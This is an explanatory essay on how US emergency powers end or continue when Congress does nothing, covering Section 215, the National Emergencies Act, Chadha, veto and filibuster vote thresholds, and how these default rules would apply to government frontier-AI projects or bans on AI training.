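# Default-to-stop and default-to-continue rules for emergency executive authority

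## What happens to an emergency power when the legislature does nothing

An emergency power lets the executive branch act in a crisis without first getting new approval from the legislature. Every such power comes with a rule, written or implied, for what happens if the legislature never votes on it again. Some powers end on a date fixed in advance, while others continue until someone ends them. The United States has used both designs for decades.

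Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, let investigators obtain a court order for "any tangible thing" relevant to a terrorism or espionage inquiry. Before that, they could demand only four kinds of business record, including those of hotels and car-rental firms. Congress postponed the section's end date several times but passed no further renewal in March 2020, and the power ended on March 15. Liu (2021) explains in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* that the statute returned to its wording of October 25, 2001, which covered only the four kinds of record, although investigators could still use the newer text in inquiries that had begun before the deadline.

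The second case began on November 14, 1979, when President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran and took the first economic measures based on it. That emergency is still in force. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), dated November 3, extended it for another year on the grounds that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out agreements from January 1981. Congress did not have to vote for the extension.

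### The two rules

A default-to-stop rule, which governed Section 215, ends an executive power on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew it. A default-to-continue rule, which governs the Iran emergency, keeps the power in force until the legislature votes to end it. A sunset clause is a provision that repeals a law or power on a stated date. A lapse is the moment a power ends because no renewal passed.

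The Iran emergency must be extended every year, much like a power with a sunset clause, but the president extends it rather than Congress. The U.S. *National Emergencies Act* (1976) ends an emergency on its anniversary unless the president has published a notice continuing it in the preceding 90 days. An emergency also ends if the president proclaims it over or Congress enacts a resolution ending it. Inaction by Congress therefore does not end the Iran emergency, although inaction by the president would. Because powers are sorted here by what happens when the legislature does nothing, the Iran emergency belongs in the default-to-continue group.

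The nature of an emergency power does not determine whether it stops or continues by default. Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, has several times introduced a bill that would switch national emergencies from default-to-continue to default-to-stop. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Supreme Court put the brakes on Trump*, the bill would end each declaration automatically unless Congress voted to extend it.

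An end date can apply to a power itself or to each action taken under it. Section 215 was temporary and would expire unless Congress renewed it. Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 is permanent, but each import surcharge or quota that a president imposes under it expires after 150 days unless Congress extends it.

### How Congress passes a law

Both chambers of Congress, the House of Representatives and the Senate, must pass the same text before it goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. A vetoed measure becomes law only if two-thirds of each chamber then vote for it. If the president does nothing for ten days, excluding Sundays, the measure becomes law without a signature, according to ProQuest's *Glossary*.

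Congress can end a national emergency by joint resolution, but the president who declared the emergency can veto it. A joint resolution has the same force as an ordinary statute and in most cases goes through the same steps. USAFacts' *Joint resolution definition* lists the narrow purposes for which Congress tends to use one, such as stopgap funding and the authorization of military force.

The Senate adds another obstacle, the filibuster. Senators who oppose a measure can keep it from coming to a vote by prolonging debate or threatening to. To end the debate, sixteen senators file a motion, the Senate usually waits until the second day of session after that, and then three-fifths of all senators, normally 60 out of 100, have to agree. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* explains that most bills can be filibustered at least twice, first on the motion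 to take up the bill and then on the bill itself. The threshold for ending debate was two-thirds until the 1970s. Michigan Public (2026) reported that in the spring of 2026, Lee and others wanted to bring back the older practice in which opponents must hold the floor and talk for hours.

Annual funding is a default-to-stop arrangement, probably the one Americans know best. A filibuster can cause funding to lapse. In February 2026 Senate Democrats used one to block a funding package for the Department of Homeland Security. *Congress Has More Power Than It Thinks* (Dreeben, Sanchez and O'Brien-Powers, 2026) reports 76 days without funding before Congress passed a bill for most of the department.

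These hurdles make it harder to pass new law but do not threaten existing law. They produce legislative inertia, the tendency of a legislature to leave things as they are because passing anything needs several bodies to agree. Inertia can decide the outcome even when both chambers vote for something else. The House voted to renew section 215, with changes, four days before it lapsed, and the Senate passed an amended version two months later. Majorities in both chambers had thus supported some version of the power, but it was lost because they never agreed on one text, which, as the digital-rights group EFF pointed out, any bill requires. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that let President Donald Trump spend defense money on a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, Congress lacked the votes to override, and the emergency remained in effect.

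### Why legislatures hand over such powers

The most familiar reason is that a president can act faster than Congress. A president can declare an emergency in a day, and Trump declared one over energy on the first day of his second term. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, counts at least 150 statutory powers that a declaration makes available. Even the expedited timetable in the National Emergencies Act allows a resolution ending an emergency fifteen days in committee and three more to reach a vote, then the same again in the other chamber. That comes to 36 days if each step takes its full allowance, not counting any negotiation over differences between the two texts or the time the president takes to sign or veto the resolution.

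Legislators also cannot write rules for a crisis they have not seen. Justice Elena Kagan made this argument for delegation in a 2022 dissent, writing that members of Congress often know too little to regulate an issue sensibly and cannot easily "anticipate changing circumstances". Justice Neil Gorsuch, who is much warier of delegation, quoted her dissent in his concurrence in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court decision that struck down Trump's emergency tariffs. He agreed that lawmakers cannot foresee everything, but he and Kagan disagree about how broadly courts should read the powers Congress has granted.

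Secrecy also matters, because a legislature debates in public and some measures fail once their targets know of them. Recipients of section 215 orders were allowed to tell only a few people about them, such as their lawyers. But secrecy weakens the vote on renewal, because a renewal date prompts an informed public debate only if somebody outside the executive knows how the power has been used. The government began using section 215 to collect domestic telephone records in bulk in 2006, and the press revealed this in the summer of 2013. Congress extended the section several times in between, while the public did not know about its most contested use.

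### Why the end is harder to arrange than the start

Congress can give the president a new power with a bare majority, because the president gains from the bill and will sign it. Taking the power back requires two-thirds of each chamber, because the president has every reason to veto the bill. At the oral argument in the tariff case in November 2025, Gorsuch called this a "serious retrieval problem". Diedrich (2026), in *Delegation Running Ratchet*, traces the problem to the single fact that the same person holds both the power and the veto over its removal. Powers given to courts or to the states do not raise the problem in this form, since neither can veto a bill passed by Congress.

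Congress could once cancel some executive actions without the president's signature, through a vote of one or both chambers called a legislative veto. The National Emergencies Act originally contained one. In 1983, the Supreme Court held legislative vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha*. The Court left in place the power granted by the statute disputed in that case, so the executive kept that power without the congressional check.

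When a statute sets an expiry date for an emergency power, the power can end without a bill that the president could veto. An import surcharge under the Trade Act, for example, expires after 150 days. Diedrich calls such automatic limits a powerful remedy, but finds that the National Emergencies Act, which requires Congress to act to end the power, does nothing to help Congress take back power it has delegated.

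Dreeben and colleagues think this view is too pessimistic. They point out that President Joe Biden signed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, even though the House had passed it by only 229 to 197, too narrow a margin to override a veto. In 2025 Congress repealed the 1991 and 2002 authorizations for war in Iraq, by 77 to 20 in the Senate and 312 to 112 in the House. Congress can also use its control of funding to bargain. In 2011 President Barack Obama accepted limits on moving detainees out of Guantánamo Bay because they were part of a funding bill his administration needed.

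These examples show that Congress can take back emergency powers, but they are weaker evidence that doing so is easy. Biden had already announced an end to the COVID emergency, and the resolution moved it up by about a month. Congress repealed the Iraq authorizations 34 and 23 years after passing them. The Guantánamo example is the strongest of the three. It worked because funding lapses unless Congress renews it, which gave Congress leverage over a power that had no end date.

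The difficulty of ending a power therefore comes more from the default-to-continue rule than from the nature of emergency powers. Under a default-to-stop rule, those who want the power to continue must get the legislature to act, and they can fail even when both chambers have voted to keep the power in some form, as happened with section 215.

### The power and the activity

"Stop" and "continue" in the names of the two rules refer to the legal power. What happens in the world depends on what the power is for. Some powers let the executive do a thing, such as collect records or build a wall. Others let it forbid a thing, such as trade with Iran. When a power to do something lapses, the activity stops. When a power to forbid something lapses, the activity can start again. Applied to AI, this gives four outcomes if the legislature does nothing:

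| | Default-to-stop rule | Default-to-continue rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Power to run an AI project** | The power lapses and the AI work stops | The power lasts and the AI work goes on |
| **Power to forbid AI work** | The ban lapses and the AI work resumes | The ban lasts and the AI work stays halted |

Each cell has a counterpart outside AI. Section 215 belongs at the top left because the power lapsed and the broader collection of records stopped for new investigations. The border-wall emergency belongs at the top right because building could continue unless Congress overrode the veto. An import quota under the Trade Act belongs at the bottom left because goods can flow freely again after 150 days. The Iran sanctions belong at the bottom right.

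Section 215 and the Iran sanctions ran under opposite rules, but in both cases inaction left the activity halted, with the records uncollected and the trade blocked. Someone who only wants AI work to halt when Congress deadlocks would want a default-to-stop rule for a government project and a default-to-continue rule for a ban, while someone who only wants the work to continue would want the reverse. A general view for or against sunset clauses therefore doesn't determine which rule to choose in either case.

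The top row also needs a qualification, because a lapse stops only work that depends on the emergency power. A government project may need that power to commandeer computing capacity or spend money outside the normal budget, but a company that trains a model with its own money doesn't need it and could continue after the lapse. The bottom row needs a smaller qualification, because the end of a ban allows work to resume but doesn't require it.

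### The question for AI

If a government is training and using frontier AI models, the most capable ones, under an emergency power and the legislature deadlocks at the renewal date, a default-to-stop rule halts the work without a vote. That may be the right result, because the models may be dangerous or the executive may be using them in ways that no majority would approve. But the halt does not bind a rival company or a foreign state. If a rival continues with fewer precautions, the halt may give it the lead, and people who wanted the work stopped for safety may end up in a more dangerous world. A ban that lasts because nobody can assemble the votes to lift it raises the same concern. Whoever drafts the power has to choose a default in advance, without knowing what the models will be able to do by the deadline or whether rivals will have stopped.

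## How many votes it takes to end a power and to renew one

The number of votes needed to end or renew a power depends on the default rule and on the president, who can veto a measure that ends the power. The counts here are for a case in which the president wants to keep the power, every measure reaches a vote, and all 435 members of the House of Representatives and all 100 senators vote.

### Counting the votes

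Under a default-to-continue rule, opponents of the power have to pass a measure ending it. The president vetoes that measure, so they need two-thirds of each chamber (290 representatives and 67 senators) to override the veto. Supporters can block the override with either 146 representatives or 34 senators.

Under a default-to-stop rule, supporters of the power have to pass a renewal. The president will sign it, so they don't need the two-thirds majorities that would override a veto. They need 218 representatives, a bare majority, and 60 senators, because the Senate's ordinary rules require 60 votes to end a filibuster. The power therefore lapses if 41 senators block the renewal, even if the other 59, the whole House and the president all want it.

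Expedited procedures are rules that guarantee a vote on a measure and bar a filibuster. Under them, renewal takes 218 representatives and either 51 senators or 50 senators and the vice president, who breaks ties and would presumably side with the president. A simple majority against renewal in either chamber ends the power.

| Rule (the president wants the power) | Votes needed to change the default outcome | Votes that block the change |
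|---|---|---|
| **Default-to-continue** | 290 representatives and 67 senators to end the power | 146 representatives or 34 senators keep it alive |
| **Default-to-stop, ordinary Senate rules** | 218 representatives and 60 senators to renew the power | 218 representatives or 41 senators make it lapse |
| **Default-to-stop, expedited procedure** | 218 representatives and 50 senators, plus the vice president, to renew the power | 218 representatives or 51 senators make it lapse |

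The default matters much less when the president doesn't want the power. A president can usually stop using it, whatever the statute provides. A president can also veto a renewal, and supporters of the renewal then need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override the veto.

Absences affect the two thresholds differently. An override takes two-thirds of the members who vote, so an absence lowers the number required. Ending a filibuster takes three-fifths of all senators, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against ending it. One chamber can also be enough to prevent an override. The Senate passed the 2023 resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency by 68 to 23, according to Dreeben and colleagues, well above two-thirds, but the House vote was too narrow to override a veto.

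### The member whose vote decides

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel modeled American lawmaking with this kind of vote counting in *Pivotal Politics* (1998). He orders legislators along a line by their policy preferences, and the outcome depends on the "pivotal" member, whose support completes the coalition that the rules require.

To apply the idea here, put the senator most opposed to the power at position 1 and the senator most in favor at position 100. A coalition to end the power fills up from the left, and a coalition to renew it fills up from the right. The pivotal senator then depends on the rule:

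```
Most opposed                                             Most in favor
1 ------------------------ 41 ------ 51 ---------- 67 ----------- 100
                           |         |             |
                           |         |             default-to-continue
                           |         default-to-stop, expedited procedure
                           default-to-stop, ordinary Senate rules
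```

Suppose senators are numbered from 1, who likes the power least, to 100, who likes it most. Under a default-to-continue rule, opponents need senators 1 through 67 to override a veto, so the power survives unless senator 67, who likes it more than about two-thirds of the Senate does, turns against it. Under a default-to-stop rule, supporters need senators 41 through 100 to end a filibuster, so they must win over senator 41, who likes the power less than most colleagues do. With an expedited procedure, supporters need only the vice president and senators 51 through 100, so the pivotal senator is near the middle. In the House, numbered the same way, the pivotal member is representative 290 under default-to-continue and representative 218, the median, under either version of default-to-stop.

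If 50 senators want to end the power, it survives under default-to-continue but lapses under default-to-stop with ordinary Senate rules. The same is true for any number of opponents from 41 to 66. An expedited procedure narrows that range to 51 through 66, since a renewal can then pass with 50 senators opposed.

In Krehbiel's model, a policy between the outer pivots, a range he called the gridlock interval, stays in place because no coalition is large enough to change it. A default rule determines in advance whether an emergency power continues or ends under such gridlock.

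Ordering members on a line from "end it" to "keep it" allows for only two outcomes, but legislators often want a third, such as keeping the power with new limits. Section 215 lapsed even though each chamber had a majority for some version of it, which no single ordering of this kind would predict.

### How *INS v. Chadha* raised the number

For about fifty years, the legislative veto let Congress end a power by simple majority, in one chamber or both. Congress enacted the first one in 1932. By 1975 it had put 295 such provisions into 196 statutes, according to a count in the Supreme Court case *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

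Legislative vetoes made it easier for Congress to hand over power. During the Second World War, it passed more than 30 statutes that gave the executive new authority subject to such a veto, and President Franklin Roosevelt accepted this condition in exchange for the authority. Presidents submitted 115 plans for reorganizing the government under laws of this kind, and Congress rejected 23 of them.

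The case that ended the practice concerned Jagdish Rai Chadha, a former student who was born in Kenya, held a British passport and stayed in the United States after his visa ran out in 1972. In June 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation, finding that he had lived in the country for more than seven years, was of good character and would suffer extreme hardship if he had to leave. The law required the executive to report each suspension to Congress, and either chamber could cancel it during the session in which the report arrived or the next one. If neither did, the person could stay permanently.

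On December 16, 1975, three days before its deadline, the House canceled the suspensions of deportation for Chadha and five others, out of 340 cases a committee had reviewed. Members had no printed copy of the resolution and passed it without debate or a recorded vote.

The Constitution requires a legislative act to pass both chambers and go to the president. The Court held that the House's resolution was legislative because it changed the legal rights of people outside Congress, and because Congress could otherwise have forced the deportation only by passing a law. The Constitution lets one chamber act alone in four cases, including when the House impeaches and when the Senate approves treaties, but overruling an executive decision is not one of them. The majority accepted that the legislative veto was convenient but did not think this made it constitutional.

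Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that the veto respected the constitutional balance because a deportable person could gain permanent status only if the executive, the House and the Senate all agreed. He and the majority disagreed about the default. White started from Chadha's liability to deportation, so the suspension of deportation was the change, and either chamber could refuse to agree to it. The majority started from the suspension, so the House's vote was the change, and changing the law requires both chambers and the president.

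White's history of the immigration law describes an early trial of the opposite default. In 1948 Congress began to require both chambers to approve each suspension, so a suspension failed if either chamber did not act. A House committee soon reported that this was "not workable" and would interfere with the House's other work. In 1952 Congress let inaction count as approval for some classes of people. The episode is reasonable evidence against requiring approval votes on hundreds of individual cases, but weaker evidence against requiring a single vote every year or two on one large power.

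The majority let the executive keep its power to suspend deportations because a clause in the statute preserved the rest of the law if a court struck down any part. Justice William Rehnquist objected that Congress had repeatedly refused to grant this power without a check on it, so the Court was leaving in place a law that Congress had never wanted. His objection applies at least as strongly to emergency powers, where the grants were larger.

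White counted nearly 200 provisions that the decision would invalidate, including the one for ending national emergencies. As law professor Jonathan Zasloff explains in Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto!!*, the National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which passes both chambers but does not go to the president, and guaranteed a vote on it. Ending an emergency therefore took the votes of 218 representatives and 51 senators. Without the legislative veto, it takes either the president's consent or enough votes to override a veto, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators.

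Zasloff thinks the two-thirds requirement also discourages members from trying to end a power. A Speaker of the House can tell colleagues that a repeal is pointless because the president will veto it, so nobody has to take a position. Dreeben and colleagues cite Justice Robert Jackson's older, more relaxed view that opposition strong enough to carry a concurrent resolution would probably force a president to change policy anyway. Jackson's view fits a Congress in which members often break with a president of their own party. Zasloff argues that such a Congress disappeared after the 1994 elections, and that a president's party now almost always has enough votes to sustain a veto. He concedes that restoring the legislative veto would not be enough if the majority party defers to the president.

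Under a one-chamber legislative veto with a guaranteed vote, 218 representatives or 51 senators could end an executive action. Congress can still restore those thresholds through a default-to-stop rule with an expedited procedure, which lets the same number end a power by voting against its renewal. The practical difference is that the power's supporters, rather than its opponents, have to bring the matter to a vote.

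The *Chadha* majority listed time limits on authorizations among the controls that "lie well within Congress' constitutional power". It also cited James Madison's remark at the Constitutional Convention of 1787, when delegates discussed how the president's veto would affect repeals. Madison expected that in doubtful cases legislatures would turn to "limiting the duration of laws as to require renewal instead of repeal".

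### The argument over retrieving power

The U.S. Supreme Court addressed how hard it is to get power back in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026. The case concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president regulate foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. Six justices held that the law does not authorize tariffs.

Justice Gorsuch, one of the six, wrote separately that Congress, unlike an ordinary employer, cannot withdraw an agent's authority on its own when the agent oversteps, because the president can veto the attempt. A power that a court finds in a doubtful statute therefore "may prove almost impossible for Congress to retrieve". Gorsuch concluded that courts should demand clear wording before they accept that Congress has granted an extraordinary power. In a passage that only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney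 Barrett joined, Chief Justice John Roberts also wrote that, on the government's reading of IEEPA, only a veto-proof majority could restrain the president.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting with two colleagues, rejected that claim and concluded that Congress "holds the cards". Most funding needs approval every year from the House, the Senate and the president, so either chamber can refuse to pay for a policy it dislikes. In 1984, for example, Congress barred several agencies from aiding the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. Kavanaugh added that Congress can also apply pressure through oversight and confirmations.

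Dreeben and colleagues side with Kavanaugh and add that whether Congress could recover a power depends on future elections, party discipline and what else is up for a vote, which judges have no special skill at predicting. Courts normally give a statute its best reading and leave Congress to respond. This is a serious objection to Gorsuch's rule for interpreting old statutes, but it has little bearing on how to draft a new one, since a drafter can choose the default without guessing how a later Congress will behave.

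The tools Dreeben and colleagues describe vary in strength. Their example of oversight comes from the first Trump administration, which tried to add a citizenship question to the census. The law required the commerce secretary to report the planned questions to Congress, and the reason he gave did not match the department's own records. The reporting duty clearly mattered, because the mismatch helped a group of states challenge the question, but a court stopped it rather than Congress. They also mention confirmations but give no case in which the Senate used one to recover a power.

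Congress's strongest tool is refusing funds, which works best against powers that cost money to use. Diedrich points out in *Delegation Running Ratchet* that it does little against powers that raise revenue, such as tariffs, so Kavanaugh's argument was weakest in the case he was deciding, which concerned tariffs. Refusing funds is also a weak check on agencies that can charge their own fees. A government AI project would need chips, electricity and staff, so Congress could stop it by refusing to pay for them. A ban on private AI training would cost the government little beyond enforcement, so refusing funds would be a much less effective way to end it.

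Bargaining over money also requires the president to spend what Congress approves. A 1974 law lets the executive ask Congress to cancel spending, but the executive must release the money if Congress hasn't agreed within 45 days. In 2025, Dreeben and colleagues report, the Trump administration asked Congress to cancel foreign aid with less than 45 days left in the fiscal year. If the authority to spend the money runs out at the end of the year, the executive gets the cancellation without a vote. A president who can do this has less to lose in a budget deal, because some of the money Congress wins may never be spent.

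The word "ratchet" in Diedrich's title comes from Gorsuch, who described a "one-way ratchet" toward executive power at the oral argument. Diedrich adds a ranking of grants of power by how hard they are to take back. The president's own powers rank highest. The powers of cabinet members rank equally high, since the president can fire cabinet members and so has the same reason to protect their authority. A president has less reason to defend the powers of a commission whose members serve fixed terms. In early 2026, Diedrich expected the Supreme Court to let presidents fire most such officials, which would largely erase that difference.

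Diedrich wants courts to consider, among other factors, how hard a power is to take back when they decide whether Congress has given away too much. The ranking is also useful for drafting. Taking back any power by statute requires the president's signature or two-thirds of each chamber, even if the power belongs to a court. Grants to the president rank as harder to take back because a veto is so likely.

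### When an end date solves the problem

An end date removes the need to override a veto to end an emergency only if the president cannot extend the date alone. Kavanaugh counted a "default 1-year limit on emergencies" among the restraints on IEEPA, but a president can avoid that limit by repeatedly renewing the emergency, as with the Iran emergency.

It also matters what the end date applies to. When an import surcharge expires after 150 days, the president keeps the authority to impose surcharges. A lapse may also change little if another statute allows much the same thing. In the tariff case, Kavanaugh thought the majority had ruled only that the president "checked the wrong statutory box". He named five other provisions that might support most of the tariffs the Court had just struck down.

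When the end date binds the president and no substitute for the expired power is available, the retrieval problem Gorsuch described disappears. Under ordinary Senate rules, however, any 41 senators can then block renewal, whereas a president with 34 senators could previously block termination. Kavanaugh acknowledged in a footnote that a determined Senate minority could likewise block an appropriation.

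The 2026 funding fight over the Department of Homeland Security suggests that such a minority can cause a lapse but cannot dictate the terms on which it ends. Senate Democrats held out for limits on immigration enforcement but did not get them. According to Dreeben and colleagues, Republicans eventually turned to reconciliation, a budget procedure that senators cannot filibuster.

A minority might have more success blocking the renewal of a legal power. Reconciliation is unavailable for large areas of policy, as Zasloff notes in Legal Planet. A bill that only extends an authority to run or forbid something would have trouble qualifying as a budget measure. The majority could instead change the Senate's rules, but Zasloff reports that senators of both parties are very reluctant to abolish the filibuster. They might change their minds if a lapse looked dangerous, but a statute's drafters cannot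 rely on that.

With an expedited procedure for renewal, 34 senators allied with the president can't keep the power in force by sustaining a veto, and 41 opponents can't end it by filibustering. The procedure still favors ending the power, because renewal has to pass both chambers. If different parties control them, either party can end the power by refusing to renew it. Anyone who regards a lapse as the worse mistake may think this makes ending the power too easy, even when renewal needs only a simple majority in each chamber.

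Congress can also use both defaults in the same statute, as the 1974 spending law originally did. A president could cancel spending permanently only if Congress passed a law agreeing to it, but a delay in spending stood unless one chamber objected. White described this as a compromise that gave the president flexibility while Congress kept final control of the budget. *Chadha* eliminated the one-chamber objection, but Congress can still require a vote for the more lasting step and allow the temporary one without a vote.

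For AI, the choice of Senate procedure may matter as much as the choice of default. Suppose Congress gives the president a two-year power to run a frontier AI project and provides no expedited procedure for renewing it. When the two years end, 41 senators who distrust the project can halt it by blocking renewal. If the power is instead a two-year ban on private training, 41 senators who want training to resume can lift the ban the same way. With an expedited procedure, either group would need a majority in one chamber.

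## Powers that last until Congress ends them: the National Emergencies Act

In the early 1970s, Republican Senator Charles Mathias discovered that an emergency President Harry Truman had declared in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, was still in force. The government was using it to fight in Vietnam. A Senate committee then found three more outdated emergencies. Together, the four gave the president hundreds of powers, including the power to seize property and impose martial law. *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers* (Goitein, 2024) traces the National Emergencies Act of 1976 to Mathias's discovery. Congress wanted emergencies to be temporary and subject to regular review.

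### From declaration to renewal

A president starts a state of emergency by publishing a declaration and naming the powers it will activate. Those powers come from other statutes, not the Act itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer points out that they extend even to the dumping of infectious medical waste at sea.

The Act doesn't define an emergency. An early draft would have let the president declare one when it was essential to the country's "common defense, safety, or well-being", among other grounds. A Senate committee deleted this wording because it seemed too broad, and left the conditions to the individual statutes. Goitein finds that most of those statutes set no condition beyond the declaration.

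Most declarations rely on IEEPA, the law at issue in the tariff case, which presidents use mainly for sanctions. It requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least largely from abroad, but presidents have treated the phrase as boilerplate. In 2015 President Barack Obama declared an emergency over Venezuela. After Venezuela's president reacted angrily, Ben Rhodes, Obama's deputy national security adviser, said the United States did not think Venezuela threatened its security and the administration "just [had] a framework for how we formalize these executive orders".

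The president's yearly renewal notice can be as short as a few paragraphs. In the latest notice for the 1979 Iran emergency, the oldest still in force, the White House distinguishes that emergency from a second one over Iran. The second emergency dates from March 1995, and the president had already renewed it in March 2026.

As a check on the president, the Act requires each chamber of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency. The Congressional Research Service found a record of only two such reviews before 2005. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee conducted both reviews, which concerned Iran, in 1980 under a chairman who had helped shape the Act. Goitein calculates that Congress should have held more than 90 reviews by 2024.

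The Act also provides no way to enforce its fast timetable for resolutions to end an emergency, and a majority of either chamber can suspend the timetable. In June 2021 the House, which the president's party controlled, suspended it for a resolution to end the COVID-19 emergency. The sponsor introduced an identical resolution within days. The House then suspended the timetable for all resolutions to end that emergency until the end of 2022.

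### Who has ended emergencies

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 24, 2026. Sorting them by the status given for each produces these totals:

| Status in June 2026 | Emergencies |
|---|---|
| In force | 47 |
| Ended by a president | 30 |
| Lapsed because no president renewed them | 5 |
| Ended by Congress | 1 |
| Unclear | 8 |

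Most of the unclear cases are emergencies more than a year old that the list shows as neither renewed nor ended. The total has since reached at least 92, including the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), dated August 26.

Of the 36 emergencies that had clearly ended, Congress ended one. The yearly deadline has had some effect, since five emergencies lapsed when no president renewed them. But a president can declare a new emergency to replace one that lapses. One of the five, declared in May 2020, concerned the electricity grid, and the August 2026 declaration covers the same subject. Another protected Russian assets connected with uranium from dismantled nuclear weapons, and Obama declared a new emergency to protect them.

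Presidents have also begun declaring emergencies more often. A New York Times analysis, which The Spokesman-Review carried in August 2025, found that presidents declared an average of about seven per four-year term between 1981 and the start of 2025. President Donald Trump declared at least twelve in the first nineteen months of his second term.

### The resolutions that Congress has passed

By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end an emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service. Three passed both chambers and reached a president.

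The first of the 16 resolutions, introduced in October 2005, never came to a vote. It targeted an emergency that President George W. Bush had declared after Hurricane Katrina to suspend wage rules for reconstruction work. Bush revoked the emergency 14 days after the resolution was introduced, just before its sponsor could have tried to force it out of committee. The timing suggests that the prospect of a vote can be enough to make a president end an emergency, although Bush may have had other reasons.

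In February 2019, Trump declared a national emergency to build a border wall after Congress had refused him part of the money he wanted for it. The declaration led to the first two termination resolutions to reach a president.

| | First resolution | Second resolution |
|---|---|---|
| **House vote** | 245 to 182 | 236 to 174 |
| **Senate vote** | 59 to 41 | 54 to 41 |
| **Veto** | March 15, 2019 | October 15, 2019 |
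| **Vote to override** | House, 248 to 181 | Senate, 53 to 36 |
| **Shortfall from two-thirds** | 38 votes | 7 votes |

The emergency lasted until Biden ended it on his first day in office in January 2021. Trump declared a new border emergency on the first day of his second term.

The third resolution ended the COVID-19 emergency, the only one that Congress has terminated by law. Biden approved the resolution on April 10, 2023, as *Public Law 118-3*, under which the emergency "is hereby terminated". POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from a government watchdog group, counts one emergency that Congress has "effectively terminated", but "effectively" is unnecessary because the law ended the emergency outright.

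Passing that law took more than a year of attempts. The Senate voted 48 to 47 in March 2022 to end the emergency, and 62 to 36 that November. The House acted on neither resolution, so Biden never had to decide whether to veto one. Both chambers passed the same text only after control of the House changed in January 2023.

In *The Constitution and Emergencies*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Canaparo and Larkin (2023) stress that Congress voted to end the COVID-19 emergency despite Biden's opposition. But Biden had already planned to end it, and he signed the resolution. Congress has never ended an emergency that a president was determined to keep.

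Members of Congress tried again to end an emergency after Trump imposed tariffs on Canada in 2025. On October 29, the Senate passed *S. J. Res. 77* (2025) to end the emergency behind the tariffs. The House passed a separate measure, *H. J. Res. 72* (2026), on February 11, 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that neither majority was large enough to override a veto. One chamber also still had to pass the other's resolution before it could go to Trump. Nine days after the House vote, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs. The Brennan Center records changes to Trump's order after the ruling but no termination of the Canada emergency.

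An emergency can also continue if one chamber of Congress does not act. The COVID-19 emergency continued through 2022 for this reason, without a veto or the third of the votes needed to sustain one.

### The war authorizations of 2001 and 2002

Congress also uses the default-to-continue design when it authorizes military force. Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it passed an authorization to use force against those responsible and anyone who had harbored them. In October 2002 it authorized force against the threat from Iraq. Neither authorization had an end date or required the president to renew it.

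The 2002 authorization outlasted its original purpose. American forces overthrew Saddam Hussein's government in 2003 and withdrew from Iraq at the end of 2011, although some returned in 2014 to fight the Islamic State. In January 2020 the Trump administration cited the authorization when it killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad.

The House voted to repeal the 2002 Iraq war authorization by 268 to 161 in June 2021, and the Senate did so by 66 to 30 in March 2023. Biden supported repeal, so a veto was not the obstacle. The bills failed because the votes took place in different Congresses, and a bill that has passed only one chamber dies when a Congress ends. Repeal became law in December 2025, after 23 years, as part of the annual defense bill. Legislators had strong reasons to pass that bill whatever they thought about Iraq, which was not true of the earlier repeal bills.

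The 2025 repeal left the 2001 authorization in force. Successive administrations have relied on it to fight groups that played no part in the September 11 attacks, including the Islamic State. The 2001 authorization is harder to repeal than the Iraq authorization was because current operations depend on it. Members who think the law is far too broad may still vote to keep it until they agree on a replacement.

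### The case for letting powers continue

Sanctions provide the best argument for default-to-continue. They are meant to convince a foreign government that the pressure will last until it changes course. If sanctions lapsed unless Congress voted to renew them, their target could wait for the deadline and hope for a deadlock. By filibustering the renewal, 41 senators could end sanctions that the target had failed to negotiate away. Banks and allied governments would also be slower to cut ties with the target if the sanctions might end within a year. Military campaigns raise a similar concern, since an enemy that knows when the authority to fight expires can try to survive until then.

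Goitein counted 79 declarations of emergency by May 2024, of which 72 served solely or mainly to impose sanctions. Most of the other seven followed sudden events such as the September 11 attacks or the swine flu epidemic of 2009. She criticizes the Act and wants emergencies to end unless Congress approves them, but she thinks presidents have generally been restrained and have clearly misused the power to declare emergencies only a few times.

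When the House has voted on sanctions emergencies, it has overwhelmingly supported them. In July 2023 it voted on resolutions to end five of them, concerning the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen and Syria. No resolution received more than 30 votes, and each lost by more than 350.

The history of export controls also gives some support to the argument from steadiness, because a default-to-continue power repeatedly kept the controls in place when a default-to-stop law failed to. The law behind the controls had an end date, and Congress let it lapse in 1983. President Ronald Reagan continued them by declaring an emergency under IEEPA, and later presidents did the same. Six of the 91 declarations are titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations", and the latest, from August 2001, was still in force in June 2026.

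The same evidence can also support the opposite conclusion, because if sanctions are as popular as the 2023 votes suggest, Congress should be able to renew them. In 2016 it extended the Iran Sanctions Act, a separate statute that did have an end date, for ten years by votes of 419 to 1 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate. Renewing dozens of small programs one at a time would be a burden, but Goitein suggests that Congress could vote on them as a package.

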